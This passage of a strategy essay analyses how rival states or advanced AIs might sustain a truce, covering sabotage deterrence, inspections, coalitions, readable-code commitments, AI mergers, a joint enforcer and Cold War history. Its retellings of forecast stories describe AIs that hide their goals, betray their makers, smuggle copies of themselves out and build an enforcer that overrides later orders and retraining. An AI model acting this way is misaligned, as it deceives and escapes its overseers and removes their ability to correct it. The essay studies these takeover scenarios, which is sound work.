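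Unlike nuclear deterrence, under which states protect their weapons but leave their cities vulnerable, MAIM requires each state to leave its AI projects vulnerable, despite strong military reasons to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats of missile attack alone and become dangerously unstable. It could last only if every serious project remained visible and easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja, who don't claim that MAIM can last forever, hope it will delay dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime that they can verify more reliably.

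### What changed in 2026

Sabotage has moved into mainstream discussion of American policy. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how human-level AI could affect competition with China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the report's author, Jacob Stokes, considered what the United States could do if China developed it first. His options included infiltration and cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called missile strikes the most dangerous option. TechRadar asked whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres, which is the symmetry that MAIM relies on.

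Other strategists want to make a rival's breakthrough less decisive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

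In terms of the earlier example, MAIM is meant to stop a rival from ever obtaining a weapon with a high *q*, while resilience is meant to lower the weapon's *q* even if a rival obtains it. Resilience looks like the better basis for a permanent truce, because it doesn't fail as soon as one project goes undetected. But the two strategies can conflict, because a state that hardens its AI industry also makes it more difficult for others to stop it from seeking dominance.

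There was little sign of the trust either would need. In September 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A researcher told CBS that China's government saw calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

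### When defence is cheaper than attack

The offence–defence balance affects *q* directly. If a successful attack takes ten times the resources needed to defend against it, equal rivals have little to fear from each other, and a truce can survive a good deal of suspicion. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, neither rival can feel safe without threatening retaliation.

Advanced AI could move the balance either way. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) break the question into several contests, including hiding against finding and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI's effect could differ from one contest to another. AI that finds and repairs software flaws might protect the command networks of second-strike forces, while AI that analyses sensor data might make their submarines easier to locate.

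A defender does not have to make anything indestructible, because it can also hide, move or keep spare copies in many places, and the attacker has to find them all. This weakens the argument of one participant in an online discussion, who expected attack to win in the long run because blowing things up is much easier than building things that can't be blown up.

Distance in space makes a truce easier to keep. If two powers live ten light-years apart, an attacker sees its target as it was ten years ago, and even a weapon travelling at almost the speed of light takes about another ten years to arrive. The attacker must aim using information that will be about twenty years old when the weapon arrives, which makes it hard to be sure of destroying everything the target has.

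Distance doesn't guarantee a long warning, though. The defender sees the launch when its light arrives, and the weapon follows after

*d* × (*c* ÷ *v* − 1) years,

where *d* is the distance in light-years, *c* the speed of light and *v* the weapon's speed. At half the speed of light, a defender ten light-years away has ten years to prepare. At 99% of it, the defender has about 37 days.

Distance also makes repeated dealing less able to sustain a truce. If rivals are ten light-years apart, news of a breach takes ten years to arrive, and any response takes at least ten more. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a truce at that distance requires a yearly δ of at least 0.966. At a thousand light-years, the rivals could discount the future by no more than about 0.035% a year. Very distant powers would therefore have to rely more on being hard to attack than on threats to punish a breach.

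Defence can support a truce indefinitely only if it stays ahead of every new form of attack, or at least catches up before anyone can exploit the gap.

### Secret projects

A power can undermine all three supports by secretly developing something new. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires nations to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence, and that this is harder than its designers acknowledge.

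Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each year of discovering a secret project, and a rival that completes one wins everything. The longer the project takes, the less likely it is to be finished unnoticed. The last column gives the share of its holdings that a rival with half the world would have to lose if caught in order to be deterred from cheating.

| Length of the project | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Penalty needed to deter it |
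|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64% | No penalty is enough |
| 3 years | 51% | No penalty is enough |
| 5 years | 33% | More than 49% |
| 10 years | 11% | More than 12% |

Inspections that deter a ten-year project may not deter a two-year one, because inspectors have less time to catch it. If AI research cut the ten years to one, inspectors would need an 89% chance of catching the project within that year to give the same protection. MIRI's essay cites the view that an intelligence recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

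Inspections are also hard to introduce by threat. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI's essay called this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as a rival's other data centres, but this would look much more like blackmail. MIRI's essay proposed drawing the red line earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, since factories and data centres are easier to watch than research. This limit would work only while building superintelligence required large amounts of specialised hardware.

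### Coalitions and the number of powers

With more than two powers, the others can unite against the strongest, which political scientists call balancing. Suppose A holds 40% of the world's power and resources, and B and C hold 30% each. We can calculate A's chances of winning using the earlier contest formula with *m* = 2, so that the odds depend on the square of each side's strength.

If A fights only B, it has a 64% chance of winning their combined 70% of the world, for an expected share of about 45%. That is more than the 40% A already has, so it attacks. If C is certain to join B, A has only a 31% chance of winning the whole world, for an expected share of 31%. A therefore keeps the truce, although it is the strongest power and no authority stands above it.

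In this model, a power facing all the others together gains by attacking only if it has more than half of the total strength. This is true for any *m* above 1, and the damage from war would make attacking even less attractive. In an online discussion of a world with a hundred advanced AIs, one participant hoped for the same limit, with no AI having more than half the power and ideally none more than a fifth.

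The coalition works only if A expects it to form. C might prefer to let A and B exhaust each other, or join A in return for a share of B's territory. Joining A is risky because if the two divided B's 30% in proportion to their strength, A would hold 57% of the world and C 43%, and C would have nobody left to help it. A far-sighted C should therefore defend B. But C may be short-sighted, or A may offer it a much larger share.

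Two powers may also unite against a third that threatens no one. Under the same formula, two of three equal powers have an 80% chance of defeating the other. If they split the winnings evenly, each can expect 40% of the world, up from the one-third it already holds. This gives them a reason to attack unless war would destroy more than a sixth of the prize or each fears what the other will do next.

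Weaker powers can use their freedom to change sides as leverage. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* advises countries such as Britain and Japan to support the United States in return for access to its best AI, and to be ready to turn to China if the United States refuses. It also suggests keeping nuclear second-strike forces and demanding the means to disable American data centres if the Americans break the bargain. One reader feared that playing both sides would lead to chaos, and power could shift dangerously fast if a supplier of essential chips changed sides.

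A third major power can complicate deterrence even if no one changes sides. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) says China's growing arsenal has fundamentally shifted the nuclear order among the major powers. If the United States, Russia and China each wanted as many weapons as the other two combined, they could never all be satisfied and would have a reason to keep building. They would not have this problem if each wanted only enough surviving weapons to devastate any attacker. Three powers can therefore be as stable as two, but only if they stop measuring their arsenals against each other's totals.

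Peace is also harder to keep among many powers. Two powers form one pair that might go to war, while a hundred form 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of war each year, two powers would have a 99.9% chance of a peaceful year and a hundred would have less than 1%. This assumption is too pessimistic, since many pairs would have little to do with each other and coalitions would deter some attacks. But having many suspects also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack, and one power could disguise its own attack to set two rivals against each other. Another participant in the discussion of a hundred AIs expected that world to last only a few years, partly for this reason.

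Coalitions can keep a truce going indefinitely only if no power becomes too strong for the rest to resist together. The others must also expect that they will recognise an aggressor and help its victim before they are attacked themselves.

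## If rivals build an enforcer, have they created a single ruler?

Deterrence, defence and coalitions all leave each rival free to attack when its odds of winning improve. Rivals who foresee this might give up some of that freedom if the others did the same. States find this hard, because a government can't prove that it or its successors will keep a promise. Advanced AIs might be able to read each other's code, build a successor that serves them all, or hand their weapons to a machine that enforces their agreement. If one of these methods works, the peace may be permanent, but the rivals may no longer be the highest powers in their world.

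### Promises that a rival can read

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The players can cooperate by both submitting the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

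With the payoffs used earlier for a truce, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If both players submit the program, the files match and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, the files differ, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form an equilibrium.

In the repeated game, a truce depended on patient rivals who could survive a breach and punish it later. Here the response comes in the same move, so it doesn't matter how much either player values the future. Offering the program is also safe, because against a rival that always defects it gets 1, the most any program could get.

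Tennenholtz proved a general version for any number of players. Each program checks all the others, and if one player's program differs, the rest choose the moves that keep that player's payoff as low as possible. As with the folk theorem, the result can support unfair outcomes. For example, two matching programs could let A cheat half the time while B always cooperates.

The test for identical files is fragile, since one stray character in either file would turn cooperation into conflict. Other programs respond to what the rival does instead of how its code is written. One of them cooperates 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, for about 20 levels on average. The chain always ends in cooperation, which every level above then copies. A program that always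 defects against this one averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this type can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

It is doubtful whether real AIs could read each other this well. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares the idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI might learn more by running a copy of its rival in a sealed test environment, but it would find the copy hard to contain for the same reasons that humans would. Someone in a similar discussion answered that AIs could learn to predict each other, as they learn to predict the rest of the world. That would help with ordinary dealings, but less with a rival that behaves well only until it can win.

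Tennenholtz's computer also runs exactly the programs that the players submit. Outside the game, B has no such guarantee, since A could run a different program on its weapons or hide copies of itself elsewhere. People can't easily do this, because each has only one body, which is hard to hide. To rely on each other's code, rival AIs would need hardware that both trusted, and they would probably have to build or guard it together.

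### Merging into one agent

A company that wants to work with another can trade with it or merge with it. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing good deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the larger company must work harder to keep its managers and staff serving its owners. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) argued that AIs could avoid this drawback. Two AIs could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they owned. They would have to check it only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

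Dai saw a possible exception. Minds that couldn't merge might rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. The process might stop once only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

The weights are hard to choose because they don't translate directly into shares of the universe. Suppose the paperclip and pencil machines build a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.51 and pencils 0.49. It will make only paperclips, rather than dividing the universe 51 to 49, because every unit of material is worth slightly more as paperclips. The successor divides the universe only if each machine values an extra unit less the more it already has. If each machine values its share at the square root of its size, a weight of 0.6 gives paperclips about 69% of the universe.

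Some AIs would refuse a merger of this kind. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that cares only whether paperclips fill at least 60% of the universe, and another that cares only whether staples do. Their successor would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to join. Both might agree to let a coin toss decide, but under standard decision theory the successor has no reason to toss a coin when one goal is even slightly easier.

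The two AIs could get around this by building a successor that picks its goal by coin toss once it holds everything they owned. The gamblers discussed earlier preferred a lottery to war but could not make the loser accept the result. Merging first would help them too, because the loser would have nothing left to fight with.

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, so each expects 2.7 from trying it, which is more than the cost. But the guesses differ, and a successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 from either guess, so it would try neither. The AIs would therefore refuse to merge.

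Under a better design, the successor would judge each parent's interests by that parent's own beliefs, and over time give more weight to the parent whose beliefs predicted events better. Both parents might agree to this because each expects its own beliefs to be right. The parent whose beliefs predicted events less well could end up with little influence over the successor it helped build.

### Would coordination be cheap?

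In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later considered what merging would mean for humans. Hanson had hoped that machines would respect human property because they relied on the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Dai argued that machines that can merge won't need law for that purpose, so preserving today's laws for them would probably be futile. He also thought that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could probably not merge with one that refuses human control, and might lose out to AIs that could.

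Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating, and had pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai replied that designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has. Some of these minds would coordinate better than humans do, and competition would favour them.

Competition would also favour an AI that enjoyed the benefits of cooperation without contributing its share. Dai saw no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to cheat each other more successfully than humans do, since they would also be better at catching cheats. If so, cooperation need not collapse, but coordination doesn't become any easier if cheating and detection improve at the same rate. Dai's argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that AIs can build a successor together and check it properly.

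Critics also doubt that AIs will have explicit goals that anyone could average. One reply is that the AIs could still negotiate over a successor's values and train it to reflect the compromise, much as two parents raise a child. But the AIs would have to hand over everything at the start, whereas parents usually keep their property until late in life.

### The danger of the handover

Rivals who don't want to merge could keep their separate goals and give only their weapons to a joint enforcer. This would solve the commitment problem, because the enforcer could hold each side to a deal even if that side later had reason to break it. But each side might be weaker than its rival at some point during the handover.

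Suppose A and B each have 100 units of force and transfer it 10 units at a time, with A always going first. As in the earlier example of coalitions, the odds of winning depend on the square of each side's strength, and a war destroys a fifth of the prize. B can expect half the prize if it keeps its word. The table shows what B could expect if it attacked just after one of A's transfers.

| Force left to A and B | B's share if the enforcer isn't working yet | B's share if the enforcer already defends A |
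|---|---|---|
| 90 and 100 | 44% | 40% |
| 50 and 60 | 47% | 12% |
| 30 and 40 | 51% | 5% |
| 10 and 20 | 64% | 1% |

If the enforcer starts work only when the handover is complete, B does best by cheating near the end, when 10 units make a large difference. The rivals could reduce this risk by making each transfer smaller than the last. Having the enforcer defend both sides from the first transfer would be safer still.

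Hidden forces are less of a threat than they may seem. A rival that secretly kept 5% of all force would have about a 0.3% chance of defeating an enforcer with the other 95%. A hidden laboratory is more dangerous because it might discover a weapon that makes these proportions irrelevant.

One side might also sabotage the enforcer while helping to build it. Inspecting an AI's internal numbers doesn't show how it will behave, and any tool the builders use to test it could be faulty. But the rivals don't need certainty. If rival A values the deal at 0.5 and war at 0.4, it should accept up to a 20% risk that the enforcer secretly serves rival B and will take everything from A.

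### Does every agreement end in a singleton?

One writer on deals between AI systems argues that competition between great powers will end in a singleton whether or not anyone wins. Fast growth may let one power outgrow the rest. If none does and none can be sure of winning, each does better to let its AIs negotiate a settlement in which every side gives up its military power in exchange for whatever it can get. An AI then holds that military power and can keep it indefinitely, because the AI doesn't die and has no outside rivals.

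The writer compares this to the American states handing military power to a federal government, and thinks an AI could commit to fixed rules more reliably than any human institution. Leaders might accept the settlement because AIs they already trusted would be running much of their armies and economies. The writer admits that the outcome could be terrible. For example, AIs loyal to a few leaders could help them take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

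The critic expects rising stakes to end in war, and asks why AI should improve coordination faster than it raises the risk that one side takes everything. But war is risky too, so a power that can't bear to lose should want a settlement more than most. The critic's fear seems justified mainly when waiting is riskier than fighting, for example if a rival is months from a breakthrough and the enforcer would take a year to build.

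### The story of Consensus-1

The best-known enforcer appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an AI forecast written as a story. In its "slowdown" ending, the American AI Safer-4 serves its makers, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, only pretends to serve its own. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of space, while China's leaders see only a decoy peace treaty. The two AIs don't trust each other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce their deal, whatever later orders or retraining it receives.

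Under the treaty, both countries replace their AI chips with chips that can run only Consensus-1. They replace them at the same pace, so that neither can gain by backing out. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reaches a similar ending from a race with more competitors. Early in 2027, three American companies are within about a month of each other, and a Chinese company is six months behind. By September, the leading American AI, Agent-4, has goals of its own and fears that its makers will notice. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. In China, the copy allies with Deep-1, another AI that hides its goals, and they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout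 the Chinese company so that neither can seize power alone. Deep-1 improves so much that the company renames it Deep-2.

The American government shuts Agent-4 down after tests leave its loyalty in doubt. The Chinese company also decides to freeze its copies, but before it does, Agent-4 smuggles itself out to computers around the world. It offers to help governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen begin to use it. Agent-4 gains access to many of their weapons, while Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology. The two AIs still put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect a loyal American AI, Elara-3, to overtake them soon.

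In December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States limits its response, avoiding a world war that might have helped Agent-4 and Deep-2, so the two AIs turn to bargaining. Under the deal, Elara-3 may do as it likes with the Earth. Deep-2 will get half of the rest of the universe, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get a quarter each.

Elara-3's side would probably win a war, yet it accepts the smaller share because it cares about the deaths a war would cause and dislikes risk. Fearon's model allows such a lopsided deal. If Elara-3 had a 70% chance of winning and didn't mind risk, it would accept a quarter of the prize only if it considered the harm from war at least as bad as losing 45% of the prize.

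The AIs again design Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain, along with a public treaty on AI arms control. Making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast links between the remaining chips, and hope that hidden data centres hold less than 5% of the total. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any time. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a limit on the pace of AI progress has replaced the ban. The AIs are fairly sure, though not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour their secret deal.

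In the following decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for space, while Elara-3 helps bring down authoritarian governments and set up an American-led world government. Many leaders had agreed to Consensus-1 because they thought the treaty was much narrower than it was.

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. This story's author thought a collapse into world war was also plausible, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, found the events a little too fast and too optimistic. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, and wasn't sure whether they reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

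### Which of these would be rulers?

Bostrom defines a singleton as an agency that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Rivals that only read each other's code do not create an agency that could do either. They would come closest by sharing a program so detailed that it resembled the moral code that Bostrom counts as a singleton in the broad sense. A successor that absorbs every top-level power has both abilities.

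Consensus-1 appears to have both as well. Once it runs on most AI chips, nobody can easily replace it, and it decides who may use which parts of space. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* calls it "Earth-ruling" and pictures its robotic police enforcing property rights. The AI Futures Project itself compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours won't rob them. The rivals still pursue different goals, but Consensus-1 rules them.

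An enforcer's only job might be to prevent war, leaving taxes, laws and trade alone. If it could defeat all the parties combined, it would probably still be a singleton, because Bostrom defines a singleton by what it is able to do, even if it never does it.

An enforcer weaker than either rival would not be a single ruler. Suppose A and B each have 45% of the world's force and resources, and an enforcer with the other 10% joins whichever side is attacked. If A attacks B, it faces 55% of the world's force and has about a 40% chance of winning everything, which is worth less than the 45% it already has. If the enforcer tried to seize power, A and B could unite against it, and it would have about a 1% chance of winning.

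Such an enforcer could save a truce that would otherwise fail. In the earlier example, a rival that struck first won 65% of the time and could expect 52% of the prize, so neither side would settle for half. If striking first improves the odds by the same factor here, an attacker that also has to fight the enforcer can expect about 44% of the prize, slightly less than it already holds.

| Arrangement | Could it prevent threats to its own supremacy? | Could it control taxes, territory and so on? | Is it a singleton? |
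|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals read each other's code | No | No | No |
| All rivals merge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcer stronger than all the parties, with orders only to prevent war | Yes | Yes, if it ignored its orders | Probably |
| Enforcer that only tips the balance | No | No | No |

### Can an enforcer stay limited?

Rivals want an enforcer partly so that they can stop paying for weapons. But if A and B each cut their forces from 45 units to 5 and the enforcer keeps its 10, it has half of the remaining force. In the earlier model of coalitions, a power with more than half gains by attacking all the others at once. If A and B cut any further, only the enforcer's goals would restrain it. They therefore have to keep paying for enough weapons to ensure that the enforcer is no stronger than the two of them combined.

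The job of preventing war may also grow. An enforcer that must stop secret weapons projects has to watch the research that could produce them, and with AI that may mean watching a great deal of ordinary computing. *Article VII* of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would have an international agency continuously check how declared clusters of chips are used. The agency could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and heat, and it could rerun declared work to confirm that the declaration was true. Its technical secretariat could update these methods, and would need to because cheats would find new ways to evade them, but each update could extend what the agency sees.

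The parties could let an enforcer apply its existing rules without anyone's approval, but require unanimous consent to change them. A party then couldn't veto its own punishment, and no majority could turn the enforcer against the rest. But if a new technology opens a gap in the rules, the party that benefits can refuse to close it.

Whether the parties should be able to dismantle an enforcer is harder to settle. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later proposal by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and the whole process stays reversible. Governments could therefore correct a mistake, but either could also prepare to leave the agreement when leaving served its interests, which brings back the commitment problem. Consensus-1 removes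 that temptation by overriding later orders, but nobody can then correct any mistake its designers made.

Mijic's suspicion is therefore right about the most secure arrangements. Rivals who want to rule out war and stop arming against each other will probably have to create something stronger than all of them. But they could create it by agreement rather than by the conquest Hanson feared, and they might keep competing in trade and ideas under an enforcer that controlled only force. If they refuse any ruler, code they can read and an enforcer that tips the balance could still make their truce safer. They would have to keep enough weapons to resist the enforcer, and accept some risk that they will use those weapons on each other.

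## What do past rivalries and AI war games show?

A stalemate ends if one power grows strong enough to conquer the others. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will prevent this by arming and forming alliances against the strongest among them. Modern European history seems to support the theory, since coalitions eventually defeated both Napoleon and Hitler.

### Do rivals keep each other in check?

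Europe may be unusual, however. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared eight case studies covering more than two thousand years, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, Rome, and ancient India and China. It examined whether states had stopped a would-be conqueror by allying, arming or copying its methods, and found no general tendency towards balance. Some systems stayed divided for centuries, while in others one power absorbed the rest.

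China is a stark example, covered in the chapter *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). By the third century BC, seven large states were competing there. The others formed several alliances against Qin, the strongest, but Qin bribed their officials, offered them separate deals and attacked its neighbours one at a time. It conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. Qin's rivals had to defend each other, as in the earlier model of three powers, but they failed to stay united even though they had generations to learn this.

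Wohlforth and colleagues found that threatened states often left resistance to others or recognised the danger too late. The main checks on conquerors were the difficulty of governing captured territory and the arrival of new states from outside the system. Neither would necessarily stop an AI, because it could copy itself to administer new territory and no unknown states remain to join the system.

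*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a review of four books on the subject, concluded that the combined evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, but perhaps not a weaker one. But eight cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. None of the ancient states could have devastated a conqueror after losing the war, so the cases are better evidence about coalitions than about second-strike weapons.

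Even a successful balance of power may not bring peace. Europe's great powers preserved their independence partly by repeatedly fighting each other, and in the eighteenth century three of them kept the balance by dividing Poland among themselves.

### How often do rising powers end up at war?

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen rivalries from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Graham Allison, the political scientist who led the project, named the pattern after Thucydides, the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made their war inevitable.

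These figures suggest a 75% chance of war, but Hanania (2021) argued in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* that they cannot support a prediction. He objected that Allison's definitions were unclear, his analysis omitted other causes of war, and his case selection was biased. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* also criticises how such studies measure power and explain its effects.

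Selection bias could make a large difference, because a rivalry that leads to a great war is easier to find in the history books than one that fades away. If Allison had missed sixteen similar rivalries that ended quietly, the true rate of war would be 37.5%. The complaint that he had too few cases is also fair, because even if the sixteen were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 48% and 93%. According to Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Allison anticipated this complaint and listed it among seven "straw men".

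The four peaceful cases are more useful for judging whether rivals need a ruler. Spain and Portugal avoided war in the late fifteenth century partly because both respected the pope's authority. Germany has grown stronger than Britain and France since the 1990s, but within European institutions it helped build. Britain largely gave way to the United States in the early twentieth century. Only the Cold War was a long stalemate between hostile powers with no authority above them.

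Allison's cases also mostly involve shifts in power, which give the declining side a reason to start a preventive war. They are a warning about how a stalemate might end, but they don't show how often war breaks out while the balance is steady.

### Is the peace since 1945 more than luck?

The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker treated it as part of a long decline in violence. He gave more credit to trade, democracy, international organisations and changing attitudes than to nuclear weapons. *Apparent decline of war* reports that annual battle deaths worldwide had fallen by more than 90% since the late 1940s, though that figure predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

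How surprising the long peace is depends on which wars we count. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in at least six wars, including the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. If such wars had kept breaking out at random at the same rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 2%. If we count only the two world wars, the chance is about 29%.

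The start date of the long peace is also debatable. Chinese and American armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so anyone who considers China a great power by then must date the peace from 1953.

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) examines 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A later account of the same data, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), reports that a new war began every 1.91 years on average. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000 in the smallest wars to more than 16.6 million in the Second World War.

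Clauset found that even if the process that produces wars had never changed, periods as calm as the one since 1945 would occur often enough that this one could be chance. The peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. He concluded that it may be much more fragile than those who see it as a trend believe.

The main difficulty in judging whether war has declined is that a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Averages over a few decades mean little because one war can kill more people than dozens of others combined, and long gaps between the largest wars are normal. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb made this argument in 2016 using data on two thousand years of conflicts, and found no support for a downward trend in war.

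Bear Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) compared how often states used force with how many opportunities they had to do so. He found no long-term decline in their readiness to use force, although it did drop after the Cold War. He also did not find that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones.

But a test that needs another century of peace could easily fail to detect a real change in the meantime. Suppose world wars used to start once every 65 years on average, and something in 1945 cut that risk by nine-tenths. The chance of avoiding one for the next 81 years would then be about 88%, compared with 29% if nothing had changed. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 75% confident that the risk fell. That is moderate evidence for a change, though it does not identify the cause.

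### What did the Cold War show?

The United States and the Soviet Union had opposing aims and no authority above them, and from 1949 both had nuclear weapons. They never fought an open war against each other before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. This is the best historical evidence that deterrence can keep a truce between hostile powers for decades.

The truce protected the superpowers much better than it protected the countries between them. In Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, one superpower fought the other's allies or clients, and the wars killed millions of people. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in Korea. The American government knew, but both sides kept quiet, partly to avoid pressure to widen the war. Limits on fighting can evidently survive some serious breaches if neither side wants to acknowledge that they happened.

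Cooperation on arms took longer. In 1972 the two governments limited their missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. They could check these limits with satellites, which each side agreed not to interfere with. But the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. Deep cuts came only with the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which also let each side inspect the other's bases.

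Verification was very important. When the Soviet Union built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defence, American satellites spotted it, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own programme, so the Soviet Union gained a weapon its rival lacked, but deterrence still held because biological weapons could not disarm the American nuclear forces. Similar cheating could end a truce if the secret project were an AI capable of a disarming strike.

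The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers closest to war. It ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly promised in return to remove missiles from Turkey. Secrecy made the concession politically easier for Kennedy. But while the leaders were bargaining, an American destroyer dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him not to.

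Computers also raised false alarms. In 1979, a training tape made American warning systems show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the report was false. In each case, people had time to doubt the warning. Faster weapons, or machines authorized to respond at once, could remove that safeguard.

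Surviving the Cold War also does not prove that the danger was small, because the record is consistent with Hellman's whole range of estimates. At his estimate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test would be about 46%. Even at 3%, the top of his range, it would be about 10%.

The end of the Cold War is harder to reconcile with the idea that declining powers attack. The Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broke up, without starting a war to save its position. One explanation is Powell's result that when war is destructive enough, even a large loss of relative strength doesn't make attacking worthwhile. Soviet nuclear forces also still protected the country as its economy failed. But individual leaders' choices also mattered, and a different government might have used much more force to hold the alliance and the Soviet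 Union together.

The Soviet Union's collapse did not create a singleton. The United States became by far the strongest power, but it could not safely disarm Russia or prevent China from rising. A stalemate can therefore end peacefully and lead to another, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

The arms treaties have proved less durable than deterrence. The United States left the treaty on missile defence in 2002. It left the 1987 treaty on shorter- and intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed only one extension, of up to five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START, the last treaty limiting the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

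All of these treaties depended on both governments continuing to want them. Deterrence can continue without them, but each government then has less reliable information about the other's forces and more reason to prepare for the worst.

### Can a truce last without a peace treaty?

On 27 July 1953, commanders from North Korea, China and the US-led United Nations forces signed an armistice that stopped the Korean War. South Korea didn't sign it, and no peace treaty followed. The armistice created a four-kilometre-wide buffer zone across the peninsula, which still separates the North and South Korean armies 73 years later.

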